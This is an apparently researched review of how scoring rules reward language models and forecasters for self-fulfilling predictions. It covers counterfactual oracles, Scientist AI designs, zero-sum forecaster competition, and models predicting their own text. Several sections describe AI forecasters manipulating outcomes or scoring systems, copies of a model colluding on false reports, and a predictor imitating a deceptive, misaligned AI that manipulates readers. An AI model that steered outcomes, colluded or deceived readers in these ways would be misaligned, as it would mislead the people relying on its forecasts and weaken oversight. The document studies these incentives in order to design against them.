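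Developers could hide only answers to quick, low-stakes questions, but they would then have to trust that the oracle would behave the same way on serious ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design in which answers are erased only in the "planning world", the model of events that the system uses to choose its answer, so real people always get the warning. But with no answers hidden in reality, there are no outcomes from hidden answers to check the system's estimate of what happens without a warning. That estimate has to be based on other evidence, such as records of bridges that nobody inspected.

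### Leaks and other oracles

The design depends on hidden answers staying hidden. If 1 in 20 of them leaks, the influence slope that affects the score is a twentieth of the usual one. For a weak, smooth influence, this cuts the benefit of exploiting it to about 1/400 of its usual size. Occasional accidental leaks are tolerable, but an oracle that could cause a leak or deceive the automated scoring system would be much more dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system.

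Developers can also select on published answers, even if their training program scores only unread ones. They do this when they replace a model because its public forecasts were wrong and choose one whose forecasts came true.

Other oracles cause a subtler problem. Suppose two newspapers put the crash question to separate counterfactual oracles, each with its own draw. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the second newspaper still publishes its oracle's answer 99 times in 100. If that answer is a warning, the chance of a crash on the first oracle's scored occasions is

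0.99 × 40% + 0.01 × 10% = 39.7%.

The first oracle therefore reports 39.7%, and by the same reasoning so does the second. Neither newspaper learns that the risk without a warning is 10%.

The incentive to shape the outcome can return if both oracles are copies of one model. A model that expects its copy to give the same answer could lower its expected loss from 0.672 to 0.346 by reporting 5%, because two reports of 5% would alarm nobody. Investors would benefit, but only because both newspapers published a figure that was too low.

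Armstrong and O'Rourke warn developers not to put the same question to a second oracle after erasing the first one's answer. More generally, one random draw has to decide whether to hide the answers of every oracle that gets the question. A company can arrange this for its own models, but it can't make its competitors hide their forecasts at the same time.

### What a capable model might do anyway

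The design removes the reward for influence, but a model could still work out that some answers would be self-fulfilling and give one of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle maximises the reward they define. A trained network might not maximise its reward, whether it is trained this way or on a fixed corpus.

However, random hiding gives better evidence than a corpus because it separates the three ways of treating influence. In the share-price example, ignoring influence leads to a report of 60%, looking for a fixed point leads to 70%, and minimising expected loss leads to 90%. When the draw hides the answer, the true probability is 60%, so the expected losses are 0.673, 0.696 and 0.984 respectively. Training therefore penalises a model for adjusting its report to allow for readers, because nobody reads the scored answers.

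The penalty for looking for a fixed point is small. It would take about 370 scored answers of this kind for the difference in average log-loss between reporting 60% and 70% to reach twice its standard error, or about 37,000 answers in total if 1 in 100 is hidden. A model that could tell which answers would be scored could also avoid the penalty by reporting 60% on those and something else on the rest. Erasure markers and recognisable sealed questions have this weakness. A draw made after the model answers is much harder to anticipate.

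### How the Scientist AI handles self-fulfilling predictions

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would learn from a fixed dataset and estimate the probability of any statement, without goals of its own. They acknowledge that even a purely predictive system might be able to choose between several self-fulfilling answers.

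One of its remedies comes from the counterfactual oracle. Users can ask how likely an event is assuming that the system's answer has no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. For the crash, the answer would be 10%. But nobody actually deletes answers or scores the system on hidden ones, so this remedy relies on the system to reason correctly about a hypothetical situation.

According to the proposal, this can fail if the premise contradicts the system's data. The probability of an event given something impossible is undefined, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. The proposal also suggests using a second copy of the system to check whether revealing an answer would cause harm. Such a check is needed in cases like the crash example, where publishing "10%" raises the risk to 40%.

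*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach. During training, the system is asked only how likely an event would be if it were to output a given figure q, for many values of q. The answers trace out the response function without requiring the system to pick a forecast. The paper describes evaluating these questions accurately as an open problem. One difficulty is that an outcome can be observed only for the forecast that is actually published.

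*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a Predictor, the trained network, and a Scaffold, code that decides what to publish. The Predictor estimates how likely an event would be if someone published q as its probability. Its training can't use the consequences of its published predictions, and developers can't choose between saved versions of it by comparing their errors after release. The Scaffold looks for a fixed point, a q that equals the Predictor's estimate of the event's probability once q is public. If there are several, it chooses by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. If there are none, it can publish the q that comes closest.

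This version therefore aims for a forecast that stays accurate after people read it. In the crash example, the only such forecast is 40%, and publishing it makes a crash four times as likely as it would be if the system said nothing. As a safeguard, the design withholds an answer if publishing it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. Here the log-odds would rise by 1.79, so any lower threshold would block the forecast, provided the designers had listed a crash as a harm.

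The Scaffold may still steer events when it picks the less harmful of two fixed points, but it follows an explicit rule instead of a tendency hidden in the network. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes using its smallest set, which would leave the Scaffold nothing to choose, but the Scaffold would then have to publish a set instead of one figure.

Bengio and colleagues let a later training run use data on the observed effects of published predictions, so one model's forecasts can still shape what its successor learns. Their safety argument also covers only a single Predictor, and they leave several interacting Predictors, like the two newspapers' oracles, to future work.

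## Can a different scoring scheme make honest forecasts optimal?

Developers who hide answers lose useful warnings and training data. Publishing every forecast and scoring it with a different rule would be simpler. Every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards inaccuracy when forecasts affect outcomes, but some allow much smaller errors than log-loss does.

### Choosing a rule for two outcomes

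As before, G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes q. For a smooth proper rule, the expected score of reporting p when the true probability is q is

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

If we put f(p) in place of q and set the derivative to zero, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

The error is the influence slope multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. For log-loss, this ratio is never larger than 0.224. In their Theorem 5, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes a rule can make it as small as its designers like. They use an exponential rule, which for a single probability can be written as

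G(p) = e^(Kp)/K.

The ratio is then 1/K at every probability. If the influence slope is never above 0.25, setting K to 25 keeps the error within one percentage point. (The paper's proof gives half the required value of K, but the theorem still holds.) In the earlier example with a fixed point of 70% and a slope of 0.25, the best forecast becomes 71.3% and the true probability 70.3%, compared with 77% and 72% under log-loss.

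The drawback of the exponential rule is that the penalty for a given misreport depends heavily on the true probability q, growing in proportion to e^(Kq). With K at 25, the same misreport is penalized 485 million times as heavily when q is near 90% as when it is near 10%. Halving the permitted error doubles K, which squares this ratio. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could pay a human expert this way, and that a model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large.

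Their Theorem 6 shows that every proper rule with a tight enough guarantee has this problem. For slopes up to 1 and true probabilities between 25% and 75%, the largest penalty for a small misreport of fixed size must exceed the smallest by at least these factors:

| Guaranteed maximum error | Minimum ratio of largest to smallest penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 7 |
| 0.5 points | 1,100 |
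| 0.1 points | 5 × 10²⁰ |

For slopes up to 0.25 and an error of one point, the formula gives a ratio below 1, so it rules nothing out. A rule much milder than the exponential one might therefore be good enough when influence is weak. But the designers need to know an upper limit on the slope, and no such limit exists when the response jumps at a cutoff.

A nearly honest forecaster may still prefer one fixed point to another. In the bank-run example, the exponential rule with K = 25 makes a forecast of about 94% optimal, because its honest score rises with the probability of a run. If the designers reverse the rule by replacing p with 1 − p, the best forecast is about 8%, and the chance of a run is 9.3%. They could therefore use the rule to favour the safer fixed point if they knew in advance which outcome was worse, but they would still be rewarding the forecaster for steering the outcome.

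### Why this fails with three or more outcomes

Theorem 7 shows that no proper rule can do the same for three outcomes. For any limit on the strength of influence, there is a minimum error that every proper rule allows for at least one response within the limit. When influence is weak, this minimum error is roughly proportional to the influence's strength.

The reason is geometric. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is the height of a landscape above that triangle. Suppose the forecaster shifts its forecast slightly along a contour line, and readers respond in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill. The forecaster's gain is proportional to the landscape's steepness, and the penalty for its error is proportional to the steepness times how sharply the contour bends. A steeper landscape raises both by the same factor, so it doesn't deter the shift. Sharper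 bends would, but a contour that crosses the triangle can't bend sharply along its whole length.

Changing the scoring rule can therefore help only to a limited extent. Under the quadratic score with three outcomes, the error, measured as Euclidean distance, is at most 0.82 times the strength of influence. When influence is weak, no proper rule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

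Most forecasts of interest have more than two possible outcomes. A language model's next-token prediction covers a whole vocabulary, and a forecast written as a news report covers every report the model could have written. Splitting a forecast into yes-or-no questions doesn't avoid the theorem if the forecaster publishes all the answers and is scored on the sum of their scores, because that sum is a proper scoring rule for the full forecast. The two-outcome guarantee applies only if the forecaster publishes a single yes-or-no probability.

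### Fixed pay and audits

In Chan's audits, a forecaster risks a fine for reporting anything other than p, the event's probability before anyone publishes a forecast. For the quadratic score and a response that moves a fraction α of the way from p to the forecast, Chan derives the best report exactly. If the expected fine is m/2 times the squared error, the best report is

p + α(2p − 1)/(m + 2 − 4α),

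as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and m is large enough to make the denominator positive. With p at 70% and α at 0.25, the best report is 80% without fines, 71% with m at 9, and 70.1% with m at 99.

Because no penalty completely eliminates misreporting, Chan's solution is to stop scoring the outcome and give the forecaster a constant reward, minus any penalty. The forecaster can then no longer gain by making the event predictable, so its best report is exactly p.

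This moves the difficulty to the audit. An auditor who knew p would have little need for a forecaster, and Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the true probability. The auditor could instead require a human expert to provide documents that show what the expert believed. But if the fine depends only on whether reports match beliefs, the expert has no reason to become well informed. For an AI system, the equivalent would be reading its beliefs from its internal states. Chan leaves open how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

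The honest report can also mislead readers. In Chan's election example, the candidate has an 80% chance before anyone publishes a forecast, so 80% counts as honest. Publishing that forecast lowers the chance to 69%.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each action the reader might take. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the forecaster gives a single figure, its best forecast under log-loss is exactly 70%. This doesn't trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

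Suppose the hospital instead asks for predicted mortality with and without extra care, and chooses the option with the lower prediction. Honest answers of 20% with extra care and 90% without it lead the hospital to provide the care, and the expected log-loss is 0.500. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise mortality above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast is then accurate, with an expected log-loss of 0.325.

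The earlier example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), with two actions that succeed 50% and 25% of the time, has the same structure.

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can guarantee both an honest forecast for the chosen action and the choice of the best action. Their example nearly proves this for two outcomes and a rule that scores only the chosen action's forecast. A strictly convex G that treats success and failure alike is lowest at 50%, so the forecaster always prefers the 25% action.

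The three main ways around this result each drop one of its assumptions. The decision-maker can choose at random some of the time, use a score that favours good outcomes, or consult more than one forecaster.

### Choosing the action at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, have the decision-maker take every action with some positive probability and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If action a has probability R(a), the forecaster's expected score is

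Σₐ R(a) × S(pₐ, qₐ)/R(a) = Σₐ S(pₐ, qₐ).

The probabilities cancel, so the expected score is the same as if the decision-maker could test every action. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. If every question might be chosen, and the mark is weighted by the inverse of that question's chance of being chosen, students have no reason to neglect any question.

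In the two-action example, honest forecasts have a total expected log-loss of 1.255. Reporting 20% for the better action raises it to 1.479, whichever action the decision-maker then favours.

The decision-maker must have some chance of taking every action, whatever the forecaster reports. If it would never take a particular action after a certain report, the forecaster's belief about that action would not affect the report's expected score, so the forecaster would have no incentive to report that belief accurately.

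The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders successively revise a public forecast for each action and get paid for improving it. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind can't succeed, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast. Choosing the action at random and weighting the scores also removes this incentive.

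Choosing at random is harmful when some actions are bad. If the hospital withheld extra care from 1% of 10,000 such patients, about 70 more would die. Rare actions also make the scores erratic, because the score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk from the market's creator to a third party, but insurance can't undo a harmful treatment. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action and may not know the exact probability of choosing each action.

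### Rewarding the forecaster for good outcomes

A score can also align the forecaster's interests with the decision-maker's. Suppose the forecaster receives 2p − p² if the chosen action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is its forecast for that action. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q, so the rule is strictly proper. An honest forecast's expected score is q², which rises with the chance of success. In the two-action example, honest forecasts have an expected score of 0.25, while steering the decision-maker to the worse action yields at most 0.0625.

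Chen and colleagues also study a version where the expert simply recommends an action and receives a payment that depends on the result. This works for a broad class of preferences, including maximising expected value, and the decision-maker never has to choose at random. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's (2020) version, the expert chooses the action and gets a reward proportional to the decision-maker's utility.

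That utility is hard to specify. If the hospital rewarded the forecaster when patients survived a week, the forecaster would do best by recommending treatments that postponed deaths until the eighth day. Hudson also warns that an outcome could change what the decision-maker wants or prevent them from reporting it. This approach fits poorly with the original purpose of an oracle because it deliberately gives the forecaster a stake in what happens.

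### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's proposal keeps a symmetric rule but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own log score minus the average log score of the others, so the scores add up to zero.

For two forecasters, let H(a) be the entropy of the outcome under action a, and let D₁(a) and D₂(a) be the divergences of their forecasts from the truth. If the decision-maker takes action a, the first forecaster's expected score is

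[H(a) + D₂(a)] − [H(a) + D₁(a)] = D₂(a) − D₁(a).

The entropy cancels, as it did with the group baseline in reinforcement learning. If the second forecaster is honest, D₂(a) is zero for every action, so the first can score at most zero whichever action it brings about, and it gets that score by reporting honestly.

This removes the reward for steering, but the forecasters might still settle on the same false report. Hudson prevents this by having the decision-maker consider only the most favourable forecast for each action, then take the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters claim that the better action succeeds 20% of the time. Either could report the true 50%, which would make the decision-maker take that action, and gain 0.223 from the other. Now suppose both claim that the worse action succeeds 80% of the time. If one reported the true 25%, the decision-maker would still take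 the action because of the other forecast, and the honest forecaster would gain 0.70.

Hudson proves that, if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium and gets an honest forecast for it. (In an equilibrium, no forecaster could improve its score by changing only its own report.) Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

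The actions must be specific, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence which dish they order. A list of every possible meal would be very long, but the diner can repeatedly ask which half of the remaining options is better. With 1,024 meals, ten comparisons are enough.

Forecasts for actions that nobody takes can still be wrong, though a very large error would let a rival profit. The decision-maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing randomly among them. They can limit the choice to actions they are willing to take, unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, so the hospital would never have to withhold care.

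### The toy experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson trained the forecasters on log-loss and included each forecast's effect on the decision-maker's choice in the gradient. Ordinary training leaves this effect out.

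Without zero-sum scoring, the forecaster became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. The distortion reinforced itself because the worse the forecast for an action, the more training pushed the forecaster to prevent that action. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy over all the actions and the decision-maker's utility kept rising. The differences were statistically significant.

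Hudson used two versions of zero-sum training. One scored the model against an identical copy whose forecasts counted as constants. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. In a second experiment, Hudson applied both to a model that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the influence term from the gradient. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further than removing that term, but its advantage over the identical-copy version was not statistically significant.

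Competing against an identical copy is a weak test of competition. The copy's score always equals the model's, so any gain from changing the decision-maker's choice cancels, leaving the same gradient as ordinary training with a stop-gradient. The dropout result is better evidence that competition itself helps.

The simulated decision-maker also had some chance of choosing every action, which by itself rewards accuracy across all the actions. Hudson found no major change after restricting the choice to actions with above-median expected utility, but that still left half the actions possible. The experiments therefore support the scheme more directly under random choice than under the deterministic choice in the main theorem.

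### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than its rival, it can raise its score by steering the decision-maker towards an action the rival has misjudged. Suppose both know that action A succeeds 50% of the time. Action B succeeds 40% of the time, but the rival believes the figure is 10%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes A and both forecasters score zero. If that forecaster instead claims 51% for B, the decision-maker takes B, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.29, because 51% is closer to the truth than the rival's 10%. Lying would still score better than honesty on average if B succeeded only 28% of the time.

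Hudson considers this less of a concern when both forecasts come from one model, since they draw on the same knowledge. The dropout experiment supports that view for small disagreements, but it doesn't test cases where one forecaster has important information that the other lacks.

Two forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding, because the scores add up to zero. But if they had some other reason to deceive the decision-maker, they could both understate how good the better action is without lowering their scores from zero. Either could score higher by breaking the agreement, but copies of one model might expect each other to give identical reports. Every report would then score zero, so the scheme would reward neither honesty nor manipulation.

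Larger groups can get stuck on the worse action without colluding if the decision-maker averages their forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters all give the better action a 5% chance and the worse one its true 25%. A single forecaster could raise the better action's average to at most 14.5% and lower the worse one's to no less than 22.5%, so it can't change the decision or gain from honesty. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can avoid this by believing one randomly chosen forecaster. Coalitions can also help, since nine of the ten could together correct the forecast and improve their scores while lowering the tenth's.

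### What each scheme requires

| Scheme | What it requires | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential scoring | Two outcomes and a known limit on the influence slope | Extreme differences in stakes, and a preference between fixed points |
| Fixed pay with audits | A way to detect how far a report is from the truth | How to audit a model, and how readers will change the outcome |
| Random choice of action | A known, positive probability for every action | The harm from bad actions, and erratic scores |
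| Reward for good outcomes | A correct measure of what the decision-maker wants | The forecaster's stake in the outcome |
| Zero-sum scoring | Two or more forecasters with the same knowledge | Coordination between copies, and errors about actions nobody takes |

The last three schemes also require that forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision-maker's choice. A regulator could privately ask for the risk of a stock-market crash with and without a public warning. But if investors saw the forecasts, they might sell before she decided.

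An election forecast has millions of readers, and no single decision-maker chooses how they respond. If the race has two candidates, exponential scoring could limit the error. With three or more, audits are the only scheme in the table that could make an honest forecast optimal, but an audit would require someone who knows the true probability or the forecaster's real belief.

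## What does log-loss reward when a model predicts text written by itself or another AI?

A published forecast affects an event only through the people who react to it, but a model that predicts its own writing controls the outcome completely. The probability it gives to a text is also the probability that it will write it. The response function is then f(p) = p, so every prediction is accurate and the influence slope is 1 everywhere.

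### A model scored on its own samples

Suppose developers draw texts from a model, compute its log-loss on them and train it on the result. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to text x, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to its parameters. If the training program treats the samples as fixed data, as it would treat a corpus, the average gradient of the loss is

−Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = −Σ ∇p(x) = −∇Σ p(x) = −∇1 = 0.

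The first step uses ∇log p = ∇p/p, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. On average, training on its own text doesn't change the model, whether that text is fluent or gibberish.

A model with a vocabulary of two words shows how this happens. Let p be its probability of writing "yes".

| p | Gradient if it writes "yes" | Gradient if it writes "no" | Average gradient | Entropy | Slope of the entropy |
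|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1.43 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.611 | −0.85 |
| 0.9 | −1.11 | 10 | 0 | 0.325 | −2.20 |

When the model's probability p of writing "yes" is 0.9, it writes "no" one-ninth as often as "yes", but each "no" moves p nine times as far, so the two effects cancel on average. If a batch happens to contain too many "yes" samples, p rises, and later training has no tendency to bring it back down.

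The samples must also come from the model's own probabilities. Many programs sharpen those probabilities by sampling at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results, so a 70% chance of "yes" becomes 84%. Training on those samples pulls the model towards 84%.

### When training also gives credit for the sampling

Now suppose the gradient takes into account that changing the parameters changes which texts the model writes. The expected loss is

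−Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is the model's own entropy. Of the two terms in the gradient of a live forecast's loss, the inaccuracy term is now always zero, and only the influence term is left. REINFORCE, with the log-probability of each sample as its reward, follows this gradient. A group baseline doesn't remove the incentive here, because each sample is its own outcome.

Log-loss on a model's own text is lowest when the model writes one particular text with certainty. The content of the text doesn't matter, so a page filled with one letter has the same zero loss as a flawless proof. If the model is choosing between two words, training pushes it towards whichever word it already gives the higher probability.

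In longer texts, the model can also gain by choosing openings that make the rest easy to predict. Suppose it starts with "List" with probability p and otherwise with "Once". After "List" the next word is always the same, and after "Once" it is one of two equally likely words. The entropy of the whole text is

H(p) + (1 − p) log 2,

which falls as p rises, provided p is above one third. A model that starts with "List" only 40% of the time would therefore learn to use it more, although "Once" is its likelier opening.

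Researchers have trained models on similar rewards. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy made repetition worse, and that after a few updates the model produced the same character whatever the prompt. Stronger models avoided this early in training but were prone to it later.

The same kind of reward can help at first. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training with low average token entropy as the only reward improved reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes a similar result by Agarwal and colleagues to abilities the model already had. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, training it to always give its most common answer makes it right every time, but the same training makes it wrong every time if its most common answer is wrong.

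### Feeding outputs back without training on them

When a trained model generates text, the tokens it samples become part of its context, but no loss is computed and its parameters don't change. So if a chatbot gets stuck repeating itself, that doesn't necessarily mean that training rewarded repetition.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this in the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (a base model is one trained only on a corpus). As it continued passages of web text, its entropy stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1 and fell steadily at lower temperatures. They also measured how a single token changes the entropy of the next prediction, and found roughly

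(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

Here H and H′ are the entropies before and after the token, and S is the log-loss on the token. At a temperature of 1, S equals H on average, so the first term averages to zero. At lower temperatures the model mostly picks likely tokens, so S is usually below H. Each unsurprising token then makes the next prediction a little more confident.

β was close to zero for the base model but strongly negative for its chat version in the usual chat format, so the chat model's entropy fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected.

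### A model that believes it is predicting itself

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a model that identifies itself as the author of the text in its prompt. It might already have this information, or infer it because its own authorship is the most likely explanation for the text. If it then predicts its own continuation, any prediction it makes will be correct. Accuracy alone would therefore not favour one continuation over another, but minimising expected log-loss would favour the most predictable one.

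This requires the model to distinguish its own writing from other text. Hubinger and colleagues expect that to be easier than writing text that passes as genuine, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Suppose a model writes a news story announcing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The model can't find the real factors, so it prints wrong ones. When later given the story, it might multiply them, get the wrong number, and classify the story as fake.

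They doubt that developers can hide who wrote a text from a capable model. They would prefer a model that continues any prompt as if the text had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. They don't know whether training will produce this behaviour, but they point out that developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem, because a model that accepts any continuation is useless for almost everything.

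This reply is convincing for failures that users would notice. It is weaker where several continuations would serve the user equally well, because nobody has a reason to object to the model's choice. G. and Lindsey gave models open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. The chat model's answers clustered around far fewer topics than the base model's. This shows how much freedom such requests leave, though not that the chat model treated the text it was predicting as its own.

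### Do models recognise their own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models can recognize their own summaries of news articles. Each model saw its own summary alongside one by a person or another model, and was asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, but both passed 90% after training on 500 examples. When GPT-4 saw only one summary at a time, it rarely said it had written it, even when it had.

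That reluctance also makes later results harder to interpret. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten newer models to pick the author of a text from a list of all ten. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and at least half of them never named themselves. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 argued in one case that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain, and in another that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet. A model can fail this test because it refuses to claim a text or has outdated beliefs about itself, even if something in the text is familiar to it.

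G. and Lindsey avoided the problem by measuring the entropy of the models' predictions instead of asking the models. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model made more confident predictions when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference in entropy was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 for those with about 70 billion.

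They also tested OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model showed no such difference on its own text. The difference appeared, for text in the assistant's turn, after the developers trained the model on example answers. In that stage the model just learns to predict fixed text, so a model can become more confident on its own writing without ever being rewarded for being predictable.

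The models may be recognising a type of author. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), the chat version of Llama 3.1 gave a probability of 85 to 88% that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people. But it gave similarly high probabilities for summaries from a base model and for chat-model text that it had not generated. G. suggests that it recognised these texts as something it could have written.

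### Do models predict their own behaviour?

A model can be wrong about what it would do in another conversation, even though its next word can't be a wrong prediction of that same word. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of their hypothetical answers, such as the second character of an answer or whether a number would be even. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on examples of its own behaviour.

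Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same examples. Llama 3.1 predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than a GPT-4o trained on that behaviour, which suggests that Llama drew on something other than the examples. The advantage was limited to simple tasks. The models couldn't predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

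Later results conflict:

- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted their own outputs better on average than other models did, without special training (p = 0.02). The tasks included naming a word that the model would write later in its answer.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did.
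- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models with two 8-billion-parameter models, and found no advantage for self-prediction.
- Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared predictions with measured behaviour on nine evaluations, covering matters such as flattery and lying under pressure. A model's description of itself had a correlation of only 0.04 with its behaviour. When it saw the exact questions, this rose to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28.

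The differences may come partly from the tasks. A model is probably already computing something about its next few words, whereas how often it gives in to pressure depends on many conversations other than the current one. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with questions about AI in general also controls for knowledge of how chatbots usually behave. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no clear improvement on that comparison.

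Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some narrow aspects of that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so each model's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

### When another AI wrote the text

A model's predictions can't change text that another AI has already written, but log-loss still rewards the model for working out who wrote it. Suppose half of a set of passages come from people, who continue with "yes" 70% of the time, and half from an AI, which does so 99% of the time. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving "yes" a probability of 84.5%, for an expected loss of 0.431. A model that can tell them apart can lower its expected loss to 0.333.

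This changes if the author reacts to the prediction. Suppose a model suggests names for functions in a program, and an AI coding agent adopts whichever of two names the model gives the higher probability. Predicting either name with certainty is then accurate and has zero loss, even if one name is clear and the other misleading. If the author were trying to evade prediction, it would choose the less likely name, and the only accurate prediction would be 50% for each name.

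These are games between a predictor and an author. The game between the coding agent and the model has an equilibrium at each name. As in the newspaper example, the starting point determines which equilibrium ordinary gradient descent reaches.

Developers can also train the model that writes the text to make it easier to predict. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes a generator that gets a higher reward when a second model predicts its text better. A penalty for moving too far from a reference model limits how much the generator can simplify its writing. If developers also trained the second model on the generator's text, and used no such penalty, the two models could settle on almost any text that was easy for one to produce and the other to predict.

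A model could even treat another AI's text as depending on its own prediction when neither influences the other. Hubinger and colleagues give the case of a model that predicts a very similar model and concludes that the two will produce much the same output. Suppose it thinks a quarter of the authors it is predicting will write "yes" exactly as often as it predicts "yes", and the rest are people who write "yes" 70% of the time. The expected share of "yes" is then

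f(p) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25p.

This response has the same fixed point (70%) and slope (0.25) as the earlier one, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is again about 77%. This reasoning can still apply when the model is asked only about the past, because the reasoning doesn't require the prediction to cause anything.

Training on a fixed corpus doesn't reward this reasoning, so the model would have to generalise in an unusual way to arrive at it. It would also have to know which authors resemble it. Llama claimed text that it hadn't generated, which suggests that a model might see such resemblance too readily. A model might also be unable to use the resemblance, since models in Binder and colleagues' experiments failed to coordinate with copies of themselves.

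### Does asking for superhuman work lead to imitating an AI?

Log-loss rewards a model for working out who wrote a text. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this becomes dangerous when users ask for work beyond human ability. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people in 1990 but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, if a prompt describes brilliant research, a good predictor may infer that an AI wrote the research and continue the text as that AI would.

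The AI whose text the model predicts might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose users prompt the model with the title page of a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, dated next year. People are unlikely to find a solution so soon, so the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written the document to manipulate its readers. It would then output what it predicts such an AI would write. Trusting that output would be risky even if the model weren't superhuman, just as it would be risky to trust the advice of a human researcher doing his best to imitate a hostile AI.

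Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a powerful deceptive AI already existing, and 1 in 10,000 to people producing the requested document. If a deceptive AI would certainly produce it, the odds are about ten to one that the document comes from the AI. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the chance of a deceptive AI existing limits how unlikely a request can safely be.

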